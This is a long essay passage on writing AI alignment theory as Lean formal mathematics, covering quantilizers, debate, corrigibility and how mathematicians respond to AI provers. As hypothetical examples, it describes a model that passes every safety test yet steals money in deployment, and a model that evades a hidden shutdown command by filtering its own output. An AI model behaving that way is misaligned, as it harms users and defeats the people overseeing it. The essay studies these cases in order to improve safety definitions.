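TsviBT, who used to work in the field, is more pessimistic. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, TsviBT doubts that one can direct even talented people to the parts of the problem that matter, because few are willing to stay with an unresolved question for years while remaining ready to revise its basic concepts. If that is right, writing a good prompt for a model may be just as hard. But a model can keep starting again from a different definition as often as someone is willing to pay for it.

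Decision theory would be a good test of whether AI's success carries over to this kind of work. It lacks a definition of "would", but it has many cases to test one against. Any acceptable definition must imply that an agent would get ten dollars if it took the ten-dollar bill. Most researchers in agent foundations also want a program to cooperate with an exact copy of itself. One could give a model some of these cases, ask it for a definition, and use Lean to check the definition's consequences in cases the model hadn't seen. The definition should be short, so that it can't simply treat each known case separately, and it should work for agents with limited computation. The strongest sign of success would be researchers using it on problems it wasn't designed for, as they did with Turing's definition of computation.

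## What would it take to make alignment theory machine-checkable?

One way to prepare alignment theory for AI provers is to write its main definitions and theorems in Lean and keep them in a shared library. The library would also include open conjectures, each with `sorry` in place of a proof. As soon as a new prover came out, anyone could run it on the whole library. It might prove an open lemma, weaken a theorem's assumptions, improve a constant or find a counterexample. Models did several of these things for natural latents once the conjecture was stated in Lean.

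In *lunatic at large's shortform*, the forum user lunatic at large issued a "last call" for writing such statements down. Game theory was almost completely absent from Mathlib at the time, so lunatic at large would have had no framework for checking proofs even from a model with perfect reasoning. Pure mathematics already has a collection of this kind, formal-conjectures, which Google DeepMind launched in 2025. According to *Scaling the mathematics open problem benchmark*, the collection's goals include clarifying what conjectures mean and showing which definitions Mathlib lacks.

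The mathematician's proposal on Manifund would do this for alignment theory, with work by Wentworth, Kosoy, the nonprofit LawZero and MIRI as candidates. For each result, the mathematician would write a short article containing only definitions and statements, then a Lean target file with the same content. AI systems would supply most of the proofs, and Comparator would check that they prove what the target file states. A person writes the statements because a model that wrote both the statements and the proofs could choose statements that are easier to prove. The plan works best when statements are short and proofs are long. The mathematician is asking for at least $7,000, enough for two months, and the project could later pay bounties automatically to anyone whose proof passes Comparator.

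### Definitions and test lemmas

One of the proposal's candidates, the quantilizer, shows what the first steps involve. A quantilizer is an agent designed not to optimize too hard. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how often a person would take each one, and picks at random from the best fraction q of that distribution. Let γ be the base distribution, π the quantilizer's own distribution, and c any cost that is never negative, including one that the designers don't know about. The main theorem is

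$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[c]\;\le\;\frac1q\,\mathbb E_{\gamma}[c].$$

If a person would cause $1 of damage on average, a quantilizer with q = 1/10 causes at most $10.

The definition of a quantilizer is easy to get wrong. Suppose there are three actions, each with base probability 1/3, and q is 1/2. The best half of the distribution consists of the best action and half of the second-best, so the quantilizer takes them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. A mistaken definition might keep the best actions only as long as their total probability is at most q, and then rescale, which leaves only the best action. If this action has a hidden cost of 3 and the others have none, the base distribution's expected cost is 1 and the theorem's limit is 2, but the agent's cost is 3. The theorem is false for this definition, and a prover could find the counterexample.

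With q = 1/4, the same definition keeps no actions. Rescaling then divides by zero, which Lean defines as zero. Every action therefore gets probability zero, the expected cost is zero, and the inequality holds trivially. A test lemma stating that the probabilities add up to 1 would expose the problem. Two more tests could check that q = 1 gives back the base distribution and that, if one action is better than all the others, a small enough q always picks it.

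*Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) separates writing a statement in Lean from proving it, and notes that writing one takes many choices about which definitions to use and how general to be. Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning. In an example from *Lean Atlas* (2026), a model translates "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying the type of number, so Lean uses whole-number division and the statement becomes 3/2 = 1, which is provable. *Lean Atlas* describes a tool that reduces how much people have to read. Starting from chosen theorems, it keeps the definitions that can affect their meaning and drops whatever only their proofs use.

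### Blueprints and proofs

A blueprint is a readable plan that splits a proof into small lemmas and links each to its formal version. For the quantilizer, two lemmas are enough. The first is that the quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. The second is that any distribution with this property satisfies the cost bound:

```lean
theorem cost_bound {A : Type} [Fintype A] (γ π c : A → ℝ) (q : ℝ)
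    (hπ : ∀ a, π a ≤ γ a / q) (hc : ∀ a, 0 ≤ c a) :
    ∑ a, π a * c a ≤ (∑ a, γ a * c a) / q := by
  sorry
```

Different provers can work on the two lemmas at the same time. The second doesn't mention quantilizers, so if researchers change the definition of a quantilizer, they only have to reprove the first.

Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, point out that real blueprints take experts a long time to write and that they read more like code than like a textbook. But a good blueprint can save more time than it takes to write. People needed a year and a half to formalize the prime number theorem, which describes how common primes are. An AI system formalized a sharper version in three weeks by following a blueprint that people had written. Mathlib already contained the complex analysis the proof needed, whereas alignment theory has much less to build on.

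Min and colleagues compare a formal theory to a tower. In their example from Euclidean geometry, the bottom layer holds basic objects such as points, the next holds definitions, such as that of an angle, and above these come notation and lemmas. The target theorems form the top layer and can't be stated without the others. The best method they knew of translated 71.4% of the statements in the top layer correctly when people had built the layers below, and no method had been tried on the lower layers. Agents have since built whole formal theories from finished texts, as Axiom's agents did with the Stacks Project.

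People also make mistakes when they write formal statements. Min and colleagues report that ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 formal problems written by people, contained 118 errors, and that PutnamBench had at least 58 in 672 problems. Test lemmas are therefore still needed even if a person writes every statement, as the Manifund proposal suggests.

A program can compare a new formal statement with a trusted one by trying to prove each from the other. If it may use any theorem, all true statements count as equivalent, so 1 + 1 = 2 would match Fermat's Last Theorem. To avoid this, a checker called BEq+ allows only simple tactics. About 98% of the matches it reports are correct, but it finds fewer than half of the real ones. It can still wrongly match n × 1 = n with n + 0 = n, since both are easy to prove. This method also can't check a new theory that has no trusted formal statements to compare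 with.

### Maintaining the library

Lean makes a library easier to update. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) give Terence Tao's example of improving a bound from 12 to 11, which means changing one number and revisiting the lemmas that Lean flags. Someone still has to carry the improvement through to the main theorems, which was the step missing when a reader lowered the natural-latents constant.

There are already models for maintaining a library that AI writes. In Lean FRO's *Tau Ceti*, AI contributors write and maintain all of the code, while people direct and review the roadmaps. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed accepting AI proofs without requiring them to be general, documented or free of duplication. Their proposal is called "merely true" for this reason, as thequantummilkman explains in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*. In alignment theory, the "merely true" rules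 would be fine for long proofs that nobody needs to read, but the definitions need closer human attention than either model requires.

### PaperFormalizer

Many results in alignment theory exist only as papers or forum posts. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that helps researchers turn their own papers into Lean. One agent splits the paper into a graph of definitions, lemmas and theorems. Another checks whether each statement is unambiguous and true. Other agents then plan the formal version, write the Lean statements, fill in the proofs and link each piece of code to the passage it formalizes.

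The tool prompts the author to clarify any statement that the text leaves ambiguous. It also needs the author's approval for any repair that would substantially change a main result, because a false theorem usually has several possible repairs and only the author knows which part of it matters most. To avoid false alarms, the tool reports a result as wrong only when it has a counterexample that fits the paper's setting.

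Its developers tried it on three of their own papers:

| Subject of the paper | Results | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment effects in extreme events | 7 | All proved, but five did not hold as printed |
| Optimal transport | 12 | All proved as printed |
| Neural causal models | 29 | 15 needed revision, 20 proved, two refuted with no repair that keeps the claim |

One false result in the first paper was a formula for a treatment's average effect when some unobserved noise is very large. The reviewing agent constructed a counterexample in which a coin flip decides who gets the treatment. In an extreme event, the treatment has a huge effect on those who received it but would have had hardly any on the others. Over all events, the two groups' potential responses have the same distribution, so the case satisfies the paper's assumptions. The formula gives an effect of 3/2 in suitable units, while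 the true average is 3/4. The repaired theorem adds assumptions that rule out this case.

The finished Lean code for that paper is about 26,000 lines long, with no `sorry` and no unusual axioms, though it explicitly assumes one convergence rate from another paper. Formalizing the paper also made explicit 94 points that the text had left implicit. Three papers by the tool's own developers are a small sample. But they come from fields with settled definitions, so theoretical alignment papers probably need at least as many repairs. The tool also depends on an author who knows what each statement should mean.

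### A formal theorem about debate

Alignment theory already has at least one substantial theorem in Lean. In AI safety via debate, two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a human judge. In the original model, the debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) limits the computing power of both the debaters and the judge. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* checks its main result in Lean for debates that involve chance.

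The claim is about the result of a long computation that repeatedly consults an oracle, a source of yes-or-no answers with some probability of "yes" for each question. The oracle might stand for human judgment. One debater states the probability of "yes" at each step. The other can challenge any one of these numbers, and the judge then checks only that step by sampling the oracle. The theorem shows that an honest debater can use limited computation to lead the judge to the right answer with probability above one half, whatever a dishonest opponent does.

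It assumes that the computation is stable, meaning that if every probability changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kε, for some constant K. With K = 10, errors of 0.01 at every step change the final probability by at most 0.1. By a standard bound, about 26,500 samples are enough to estimate one probability to within 0.01 with 99% confidence. That number doesn't depend on how many steps the computation has, but it is large if each sample is a person's judgment.

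The Lean version counts only oracle calls as time and leaves out the paper's results about memory. It also improves on the paper slightly, because it requires stability only around the actual oracle rather than around every possible one. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the result "a fairly simple theorem" but noted that the basic setting was now available for follow-up results.

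### Expected utility in Lean

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is the usual justification for treating a rational agent as maximizing expected utility. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. If the preferences satisfy a few axioms, one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. Suppose someone likes a car best, a vacation next and cash least. If the car has utility 1 and the cash 0, the vacation's utility is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between the vacation and a lottery that gives the car with probability p and the cash otherwise. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

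*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) reports a Lean proof that, for a finite set of outcomes, such utilities exist and are unique. The axioms are that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences don't run in circles, and that they satisfy continuity and independence. Independence means that if the agent prefers lottery p to lottery q, mixing both with the same third lottery doesn't reverse the preference.

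Li's continuity axiom, as printed, is too strong. In the standard version, if p is strictly better than q and q is strictly better than r, then some mixture of p and r must be strictly better than q. Li's version also applies when p and q are equally good. Let p and q both be a guaranteed $10, and let r be nothing. The axiom then requires some gamble between $10 and nothing to be strictly better than a guaranteed $10. But independence implies that the guaranteed $10 is strictly better than every such gamble. Any strict preference leads to the same contradiction, so only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy the printed axioms.

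The theorem therefore covers no interesting case. Testing the lemma that an agent maximizing its expected money should satisfy the axioms would have shown the problem. An earlier version in the proof assistant Isabelle, *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (2018), includes this kind of test by proving that every expected-utility maximizer satisfies its axioms, as well as the converse. Li's axiom needs only a small repair, to require strict preferences. A prover could then drop Li's separate condition about equally good lotteries, which follows from the other axioms.

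Other parts of decision theory and machine learning are in Lean too. *Geometric Formalization of First-Order Stochastic Dominance in N Dimensions* (2025) deals with cases where one lottery is better than another for everyone who prefers more to less. The ArtificialTheorems library, described in gasstationmanager's *Updates* (2026), covers the convergence of stochastic gradient descent and the theory of proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters for reporting their true probabilities.

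### Corrigibility and shutdown

Some theorems about corrigibility exist on paper. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) lists requirements, including that an agent must neither prevent nor seek its own shutdown and that any successors it builds must respect shutdown commands. It then proposes a design meant to satisfy them, assuming that people are reasonably vigilant. The remaining difficulty is training a system to learn the design's objectives accurately. The paper's theorems would be good candidates for Lean because formalizing them would show exactly what "vigilant" has to mean.

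Zarncke (2026), in *The open problems of the AI alignment field and their cruxes*, took a broader approach and, with help from Claude Fable, wrote Lean propositions for about a dozen open problems. The one for corrigibility reads:

```lean
axiom MB4_correction_legitimacy :
  ∀ A : System, CorrectionIntegrity A → PreservesCorrectionOperator A
```

Lean accepts this because it is an axiom, whether or not it is true of real systems. Zarncke intended these axioms as hypotheses for others to test, and some parts of the project derive small results without them.

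One of these results is that a debate with a correct judge reaches the truth. A reader of the code objected that the judge in this version could easily work out the answer without debaters. The reader also found that another theorem with "debate" in its name was a trivial inequality between whole numbers. Zarncke agreed on both points. The doubly-efficient theorem, by contrast, bounds how much work the judge has to do, which is the reason for having a debate.

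### What proofs cost now

The best-known example of expensive verification is seL4, an operating system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would make verification cheaper, because a model's mistakes in a proof do no harm when a checker rejects them.

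Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The proofs fill 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The team started from 239 existing tests that feed random inputs to a library and check for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, within a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

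The two projects proved different kinds of things. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what a detailed specification requires, which is stronger than showing that a program won't crash, since a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers. But no team of people could have written 180 million lines of proof, so the human effort per line has clearly fallen sharply. A library of alignment theory would need far fewer lines, and most of the human work would go into the statements.

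### Verified software and verified theory

Verified software is useful to people who never read the proof, because almost everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash and the proof is about code they can run. A theorem about quantilizers is useful for what researchers learn from it and build on it, since it doesn't make any program safer by itself. A proof that nobody understands is therefore much less useful to these researchers than to the users of a library.

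The specification is also harder to write. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs of software get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to choosing the right model, assumptions and specification. For much of agent foundations, that choice is the research problem. Their company, Runtime Verification, sells this sort of work, so they have an interest in the claim, but the 123 libraries are consistent with it, since the team could take its specifications from existing tests.

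Software verification can still help make AI safe in a more ordinary way. Developers could prove that the code around a model doesn't leak memory or mishandle an input, without proving anything about the model. *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* warns that investment in companies that use Lean doesn't improve AI security by default, and that someone has to direct those companies' tools at the right problems.

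### Is it too early?

Many researchers would object that alignment theory isn't ready for a formal library. Once hundreds of lemmas depend on a definition, people will hesitate to replace it. Newcomers may also assume that the field has agreed on whatever is in the library. In a young field, this could keep a poor definition in use for years.

Formalizing a definition early is less risky than it used to be. Changing one once meant months of tedious repairs, but agents can now do much of that work. A library can also hold rival definitions side by side, with theorems about how they differ, and lemmas like `cost_bound` hold unchanged when a definition changes. However, people can still become attached to a definition even when repairs are easy. It seems sensible to begin with results whose definitions are fairly stable, such as quantilizers, natural latents and debate, and to label anything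 about corrigibility as a candidate.

Another objection is that people can speculate idly in mathematics as easily as in words. They find an elegant model, prove things about it and stop asking whether it describes anything. Lean could make this worse, since code that compiles looks more serious than a sketch. Zarncke's debate theorems show this danger, but because they were written in Lean, a reader could point to the exact lines that were trivial and get a clear concession. The same dispute in prose might have gone on much longer.

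The most serious objection concerns deployed systems. The forum post *Speedrunning 4 mistakes you make*, by someone with four years' experience with proof assistants, calls formal verification for alignment "the trick that never works". It mainly argues that a proof closes only the gap between the specification and the code, while the gap between the world and the specification does more damage. It also questions whether people can express properties such as non-deception in a formal language at all.

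In the replies, a commenter suggested comparing alignment proposals by the assumptions each one needs, and measuring progress by how many broad assumptions researchers replace with better-grounded ones. For example, *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down and testing it inside a sandbox, so that a system able to escape would reveal this by pressing its own off switch. An informal proof that this prevents the deployment of dangerous systems needs four assumptions: the developers foresaw every dangerous capability when they built the sandbox, capabilities don't jump too far between one system and the next, the AI really pursues the goal, and people stop building stronger systems once one has pressed the switch.

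The proof is a few lines long, and Lean could check it easily. That would add little confidence, because all of the doubt is about the assumptions. As the post's author replied, formal methods do not check assumptions. Experimenters can still use a formal theorem to decide what to measure. For debate, they would need to measure how much the final answer changes when people's judgments shift slightly at every step.

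## What is left for people when proofs are cheap?

Mathematicians disagree about what AI leaves for them to do. Some think people should decide which problems and definitions matter, while others expect models to become better at that too. The disagreement matters for alignment theory because a badly chosen definition can make a true theorem about safety useless.

### Deciding which mathematics matters

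In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, the Princeton theorist Mark Braverman (2026) argues that once machines can supply proofs, mathematicians can no longer take the importance of proving a famous conjecture for granted. They have to argue openly about which results are valuable and why. Critics call this moving the goalposts. Braverman replies that moving them is part of the job, and that nobody would blame appraisers for cutting the price of gold the same day someone learned to make it.

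Braverman sees a role for people even if AI surpasses them. Models can help explore and evaluate questions, but he thinks they can't decide what matters to people. He also expects society to need many mathematically trained people to keep control of machines that do most of the thinking.

Four months earlier, in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, the programmer Fernando Borretti (2026) had rejected the idea that people will go on directing the research. Borretti expects models to surpass people in taste and intuition, so that eventually a person who chooses problems for the models will get worse results than one who just gives them a proof checker and pays for their use. Borretti expects the same of teaching and of choosing which results belong in a shared library, and predicts that companies will lose to their competitors if they wait for people to understand each result.

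Braverman and Borretti are partly answering different questions. Models may well become better at predicting whether a line of research will lead anywhere, but people still decide whether they want to know the answer. Similarly, a patient can let a doctor choose the treatment without letting the doctor decide what counts as a good life. Both writers could therefore be right, but the job Braverman leaves for mathematicians would then be much smaller than choosing problems is today. He wants to keep many people in that job because, he argues, a community can judge what is worthwhile only if plenty of its members are doing mathematics.

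Borretti takes seriously the objection that people still play chess although computers play it far better. Borretti replies that chess has no use outside the game, while mathematics drives science and engineering, so companies will compete to automate it. This is a good reply for mathematics that has applications. But Braverman points out that most theorems have no direct practical use, and for those the comparison with chess still holds. Borretti also doubts that many people would keep doing mathematics if nobody else cared about their results.

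There is little evidence yet about how well models choose research directions. Borretti concedes that reinforcement learning may work less well where no program can check the answer, and choosing good problems seems to be such a case. In March 2026, David Lorell found models almost useless for novel ideas. By August, Claude Opus 5 could refute a conjecture about natural latents and suggest a replacement. But it can take years to learn whether a research direction was good, so both observations are weak evidence.

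### Theorems as a proxy for understanding

David Bessis left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) starts from the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. On this view, mathematicians rewarded theorems because proving a hard one usually required understanding, and that reason would no longer hold if a model could prove the theorem without giving anyone the understanding.

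Bessis's main example is a theorem from a paper he never submitted to a journal. The theorem was easy to state, and its proof took a few pages. The hard part was sensing that some theorem of this kind should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. His reputation came from a later paper, which used one of those definitions to solve a well-known problem about groups of symmetries. According to Bessis, under the profession's unwritten rules, definitions earn no credit and explanatory writing counts against its author.

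The example also shows that theorems do more than earn credit, since solving the well-known problem was good evidence that the definition was worth having. In *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, Goedecke (2026) illustrates why definitions need such evidence by inventing a useless one, the set of whole numbers whose digits add up to a prime, which contains 11 and 12 but not 13. Mathematicians could once justify a definition by using it to prove a hard theorem. If a model can prove the theorem without the definition, they will need another test, such as whether the definition helps people predict which other statements are true.

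Some people doubt that the profession valued understanding before AI arrived. A petition in September 2026 warned that mathematicians might be "forced" to abandon a project when a language model proved the same result first, even if their own approach would have brought new insights. Sussman (2026), in *Only Anatevka*, asks who would be forcing them, since a second proof by another route still adds understanding and mathematicians themselves chose to reward whoever comes first.

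*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration that Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists signed that month, objects to AI companies using open problems as benchmarks and warns that mass-producing answers could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. Sussman's reply that mathematicians can fix some of this themselves applies here too, in part. For example, Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate*, proposes that universities give a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of credit they have given new proofs. This would reward work like Dana Moshkovitz's lecture on the Unique Games proof. But committees would find explanations harder to compare than theorems, and if Borretti is right, models will soon write better explanations than people do.

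### How progress could stall

*The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) tells a story, meant as a future to avoid and not as a prediction, in which AI becomes far better than people at mathematics and progress stalls anyway. The story begins with events that had already happened by August 2026. Three groups found very similar proofs of Feige's conjecture, a claim about sums of independent random numbers, at almost the same time, and two of them disclosed that AI had found theirs. After Levent Alpöge posted Claude Fable's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an internal OpenAI model reproduced it, and Anthropic reproduced many of OpenAI's results. This repeated work added little beyond showing that current models could solve the problems.

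In Litt's scenario for 2027, universities still reward papers, so the best career move is to let a model pick conjectures, solve them and check the answers. Someone can produce several short papers a day this way without reading them. In 2028, formalization becomes easy enough to repair many errors in older papers. But the formal proof may differ from the printed one, so people can trust the old theorems more easily than the ideas behind them. From 2029, models also build theories and choose conjectures, and it is unclear who reads the results or how anyone trains new mathematicians.

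The story convincingly explains how people could stop understanding mathematics, but it is less clear why mathematics itself would stall if models can do everything in it, including building theories. Models could continue without human readers unless they needed people's judgment about what is worth pursuing, and Braverman and Borretti disagree about whether they would. In a sequel, *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) calls the stall plausible if academic mathematics doesn't adapt, but expects it to adapt. People could then understand more mathematics than they do now, even if models produce most of it.

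Litt also doubts that people will have to check whether formal statements match their intended meaning. That may be right for a published theorem, because a model can compare the Lean code with the text. But when researchers are still choosing the definition, there is no text to compare the code with.

### Should people still post open problems?

Anyone can invent an open problem, for example by asking for a digit of π too far out to compute. We would learn nothing from solving most such problems, and Tao (2026) compares this to a country surrounded by ocean but short of drinking water. Mathematicians used to find promising problems by noticing which ones were just beyond current methods. AI has made that harder, because it solves many problems at every level and its limits are unclear. AI companies make those limits harder to judge by not disclosing their failures.

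Promising problems have therefore become the scarce resource. Tao warns that even a rumor that someone is working on one can prompt a large AI effort that solves it before the original project reaches its full potential. This gives mathematicians a reason to keep good ideas secret, which would break with centuries of open science. Several of Litt's colleagues already refuse to discuss unfinished work.

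András Juhász of Oxford argues in *AI and Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but shouldn't keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

Whether to post a problem depends on what one wants from it. John Wentworth and David Lorell offered their $500 bounty because the natural-latents conjecture was blocking their other work. If a stranger's model had proved it the next day, they would have saved four months. For a problem like that, a rumor that attracts a thousand AI agents helps, and posting the problem in a public library of formal conjectures is a good way to start such a rumor.

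Other problems are valuable mainly for what people learn while working on them, and a bounty for the proof alone doesn't reward that learning. Even the natural-latents proof has so far explained little. A sponsor could pay half the bounty for a checked proof and half for an explanation that another researcher can use. Sponsors could also ask entrants to report failed attempts, which would help show AI's limits.

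Secrecy would probably do more harm in agent foundations than in a large field, because agent foundations has few researchers and they need one another's criticism. But posting a half-formed definition is also risky, because hundreds of machine-made theorems about it could make the definition look more established than it is.

### New rules for conferences and hiring

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027. Its program committee explains that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. The conference makes submissions public under the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, while the two previous editions had drawn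 about 800.

The video tests something that a written paper no longer tests, though an author could rehearse an explanation that a model wrote. Live questions are harder to prepare for. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) recommends that universities rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when they hire, and stop treating papers alone as decisive. A group of theory faculty has given hiring committees similar advice, which Lance Fortnow discusses in *How Will We Judge?* (2026). The group suggests that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, along with any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them.

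These measures give people a reason to understand the proofs they submit. They do less for someone like Bessis, whose best work was a set of definitions followed by an easy theorem. A committee could ask candidates why they chose a definition and which alternatives they rejected, but its members would need to know the subject well to judge the answers.

### When a theorem is a reason to trust a system

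A theorem in pure mathematics can be worth proving just for the insight it brings. Alignment researchers often also want a theorem as a reason to trust an AI system. For that purpose, nobody needs to enjoy the proof or even read it, but somebody has to know that the theorem is about the right thing. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that one can't separate useful answers from understanding, because people who lack understanding can't work out what to ask.

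Suppose a company wants to prove that its model is safe. It would like to show that the model will rarely do harm once people are using it, but it can't prove that. So it calls a model "safe" if the model responds harmfully to at most a fraction ε of prompts drawn from a fixed test distribution T. Now there is an easy theorem. If a model isn't safe in this sense, the probability that it passes n independent tests is at most

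$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

With ε = 0.001 and 3,000 tests, this is just under 5%. If the model gives 3,000 harmless responses, the company can announce with 95% confidence that the model is safe.

Suppose that one in five real requests, but no test, gives the model access to a live bank account, and that the model steals the money whenever it can. It passes every test but causes harm in 20% of real requests. Lean would still accept the theorem because the mathematics is correct. The company chose a definition of "safe" that it could prove something about, and that definition leaves out the harm people care about.

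An extra assumption makes the theorem relevant to real use. Let D be the distribution of real requests, and let d be the largest difference between the probabilities that T and D give to any set of requests. If the model always treats the same request in the same way, then

$$\text{harm under } D \;\le\; \text{harm under } T + d.$$

In the example, d is at least 0.2, so the theorem can't guarantee a harm rate below 20%. The guarantee is useful only if d is small, which the company can't prove because it doesn't know what people will ask. A prover could supply both inequalities in seconds, but people would still have to notice that the first doesn't cover bank accounts and find out how much real requests differ from the tests.

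A company that wants to release a model has a reason to prefer a definition that its model meets, so it is safer for someone else to choose the definition in advance. The thieving model would be a good test case, since the definition should exclude it.

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, an October 2025 talk, Aaronson describes alignment as a problem of this kind. Any model a reputable company releases will already have behaved well in testing, and the question is whether it will keep doing so in situations unlike the tests. Aaronson would like theorems that explain when this happens, as PAC learning and VC dimension did for training and test data from the same distribution. Many of the talk's other open questions are requests for a definition.

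One example is a hidden shutdown command. Developers might train a model to switch itself off when it sees a secret phrase, and conceal this so well that even the model can't find the phrase in its own weights. The model can still defeat the command by running inside a simple program that watches its output and replaces any shutdown signal with something else, so proving that the phrase is undetectable doesn't prove that the command will work. "Undetectable" is still an attractive definition because cryptography offers ways to prove it. Goldwasser and colleagues argued in 2022 that such proofs are possible for some kinds of model, though other researchers have since pointed out technical problems.

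Aaronson therefore asks how to define an "unremovable" backdoor, one that a model can remove only by damaging its own abilities. A first attempt might require that no quick change to the system can disable the shutdown while leaving its ordinary behavior unchanged. But if the model never sends a shutdown signal in ordinary use, the simple program can block the signal without affecting anything else, so the model fails the definition. A model that has to send the same signal to finish 1% of its ordinary tasks would fail those tasks if the signal were blocked. Researchers would then have to decide whether losing those tasks is enough to deter a system that is trying to stay on.

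Debate raises the difficulty more directly. Complexity theorists have proved that a weak verifier can check claims by a much more powerful prover, but their theorems require the claim to be stated mathematically. Aaronson asks how anyone would state "this AI will be nice" mathematically, and suggests that doing so may be 90% of the problem. Roth's graduate course *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, taught in autumn 2026, covers debate, the conditions under which an AI would let people switch it off, and "assumption audits".

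Even a precise question can need work before a prover can usefully attempt it. Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center, asked about networks that take 2n bits and return n numbers, where an output with only negative numbers represents a catastrophe. If the signs behaved like coin flips, each input would cause a catastrophe with probability 2^(−n). About 2^n of the 2^(2n) inputs would then cause one, or about a thousand in a million when n = 10. A network with no catastrophes would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and Christiano conjectured that there is always short evidence distinguishing such a network from a random one. Aaronson is skeptical, because a network might avoid every catastrophe for reasons too complicated for anyone to find.

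Christiano posed the question for random circuits because random neural networks were harder to handle. Each unit in a network applies an activation function to its input. With some activation functions, a random network returns nearly the same output for every input, and the question makes little sense. Aaronson and John Dunbar studied networks that are exponentially wider than they are deep. They proved that outputs for different inputs quickly become uncorrelated exactly when the activation function averages zero on standard normal inputs. The common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, so subtracting that amount makes it meet the condition. (Aaronson's post gives the constant as 1/√π, which is too large.) Their theorem identifies neural networks for which Christiano's question is worth asking, but doesn't answer it.
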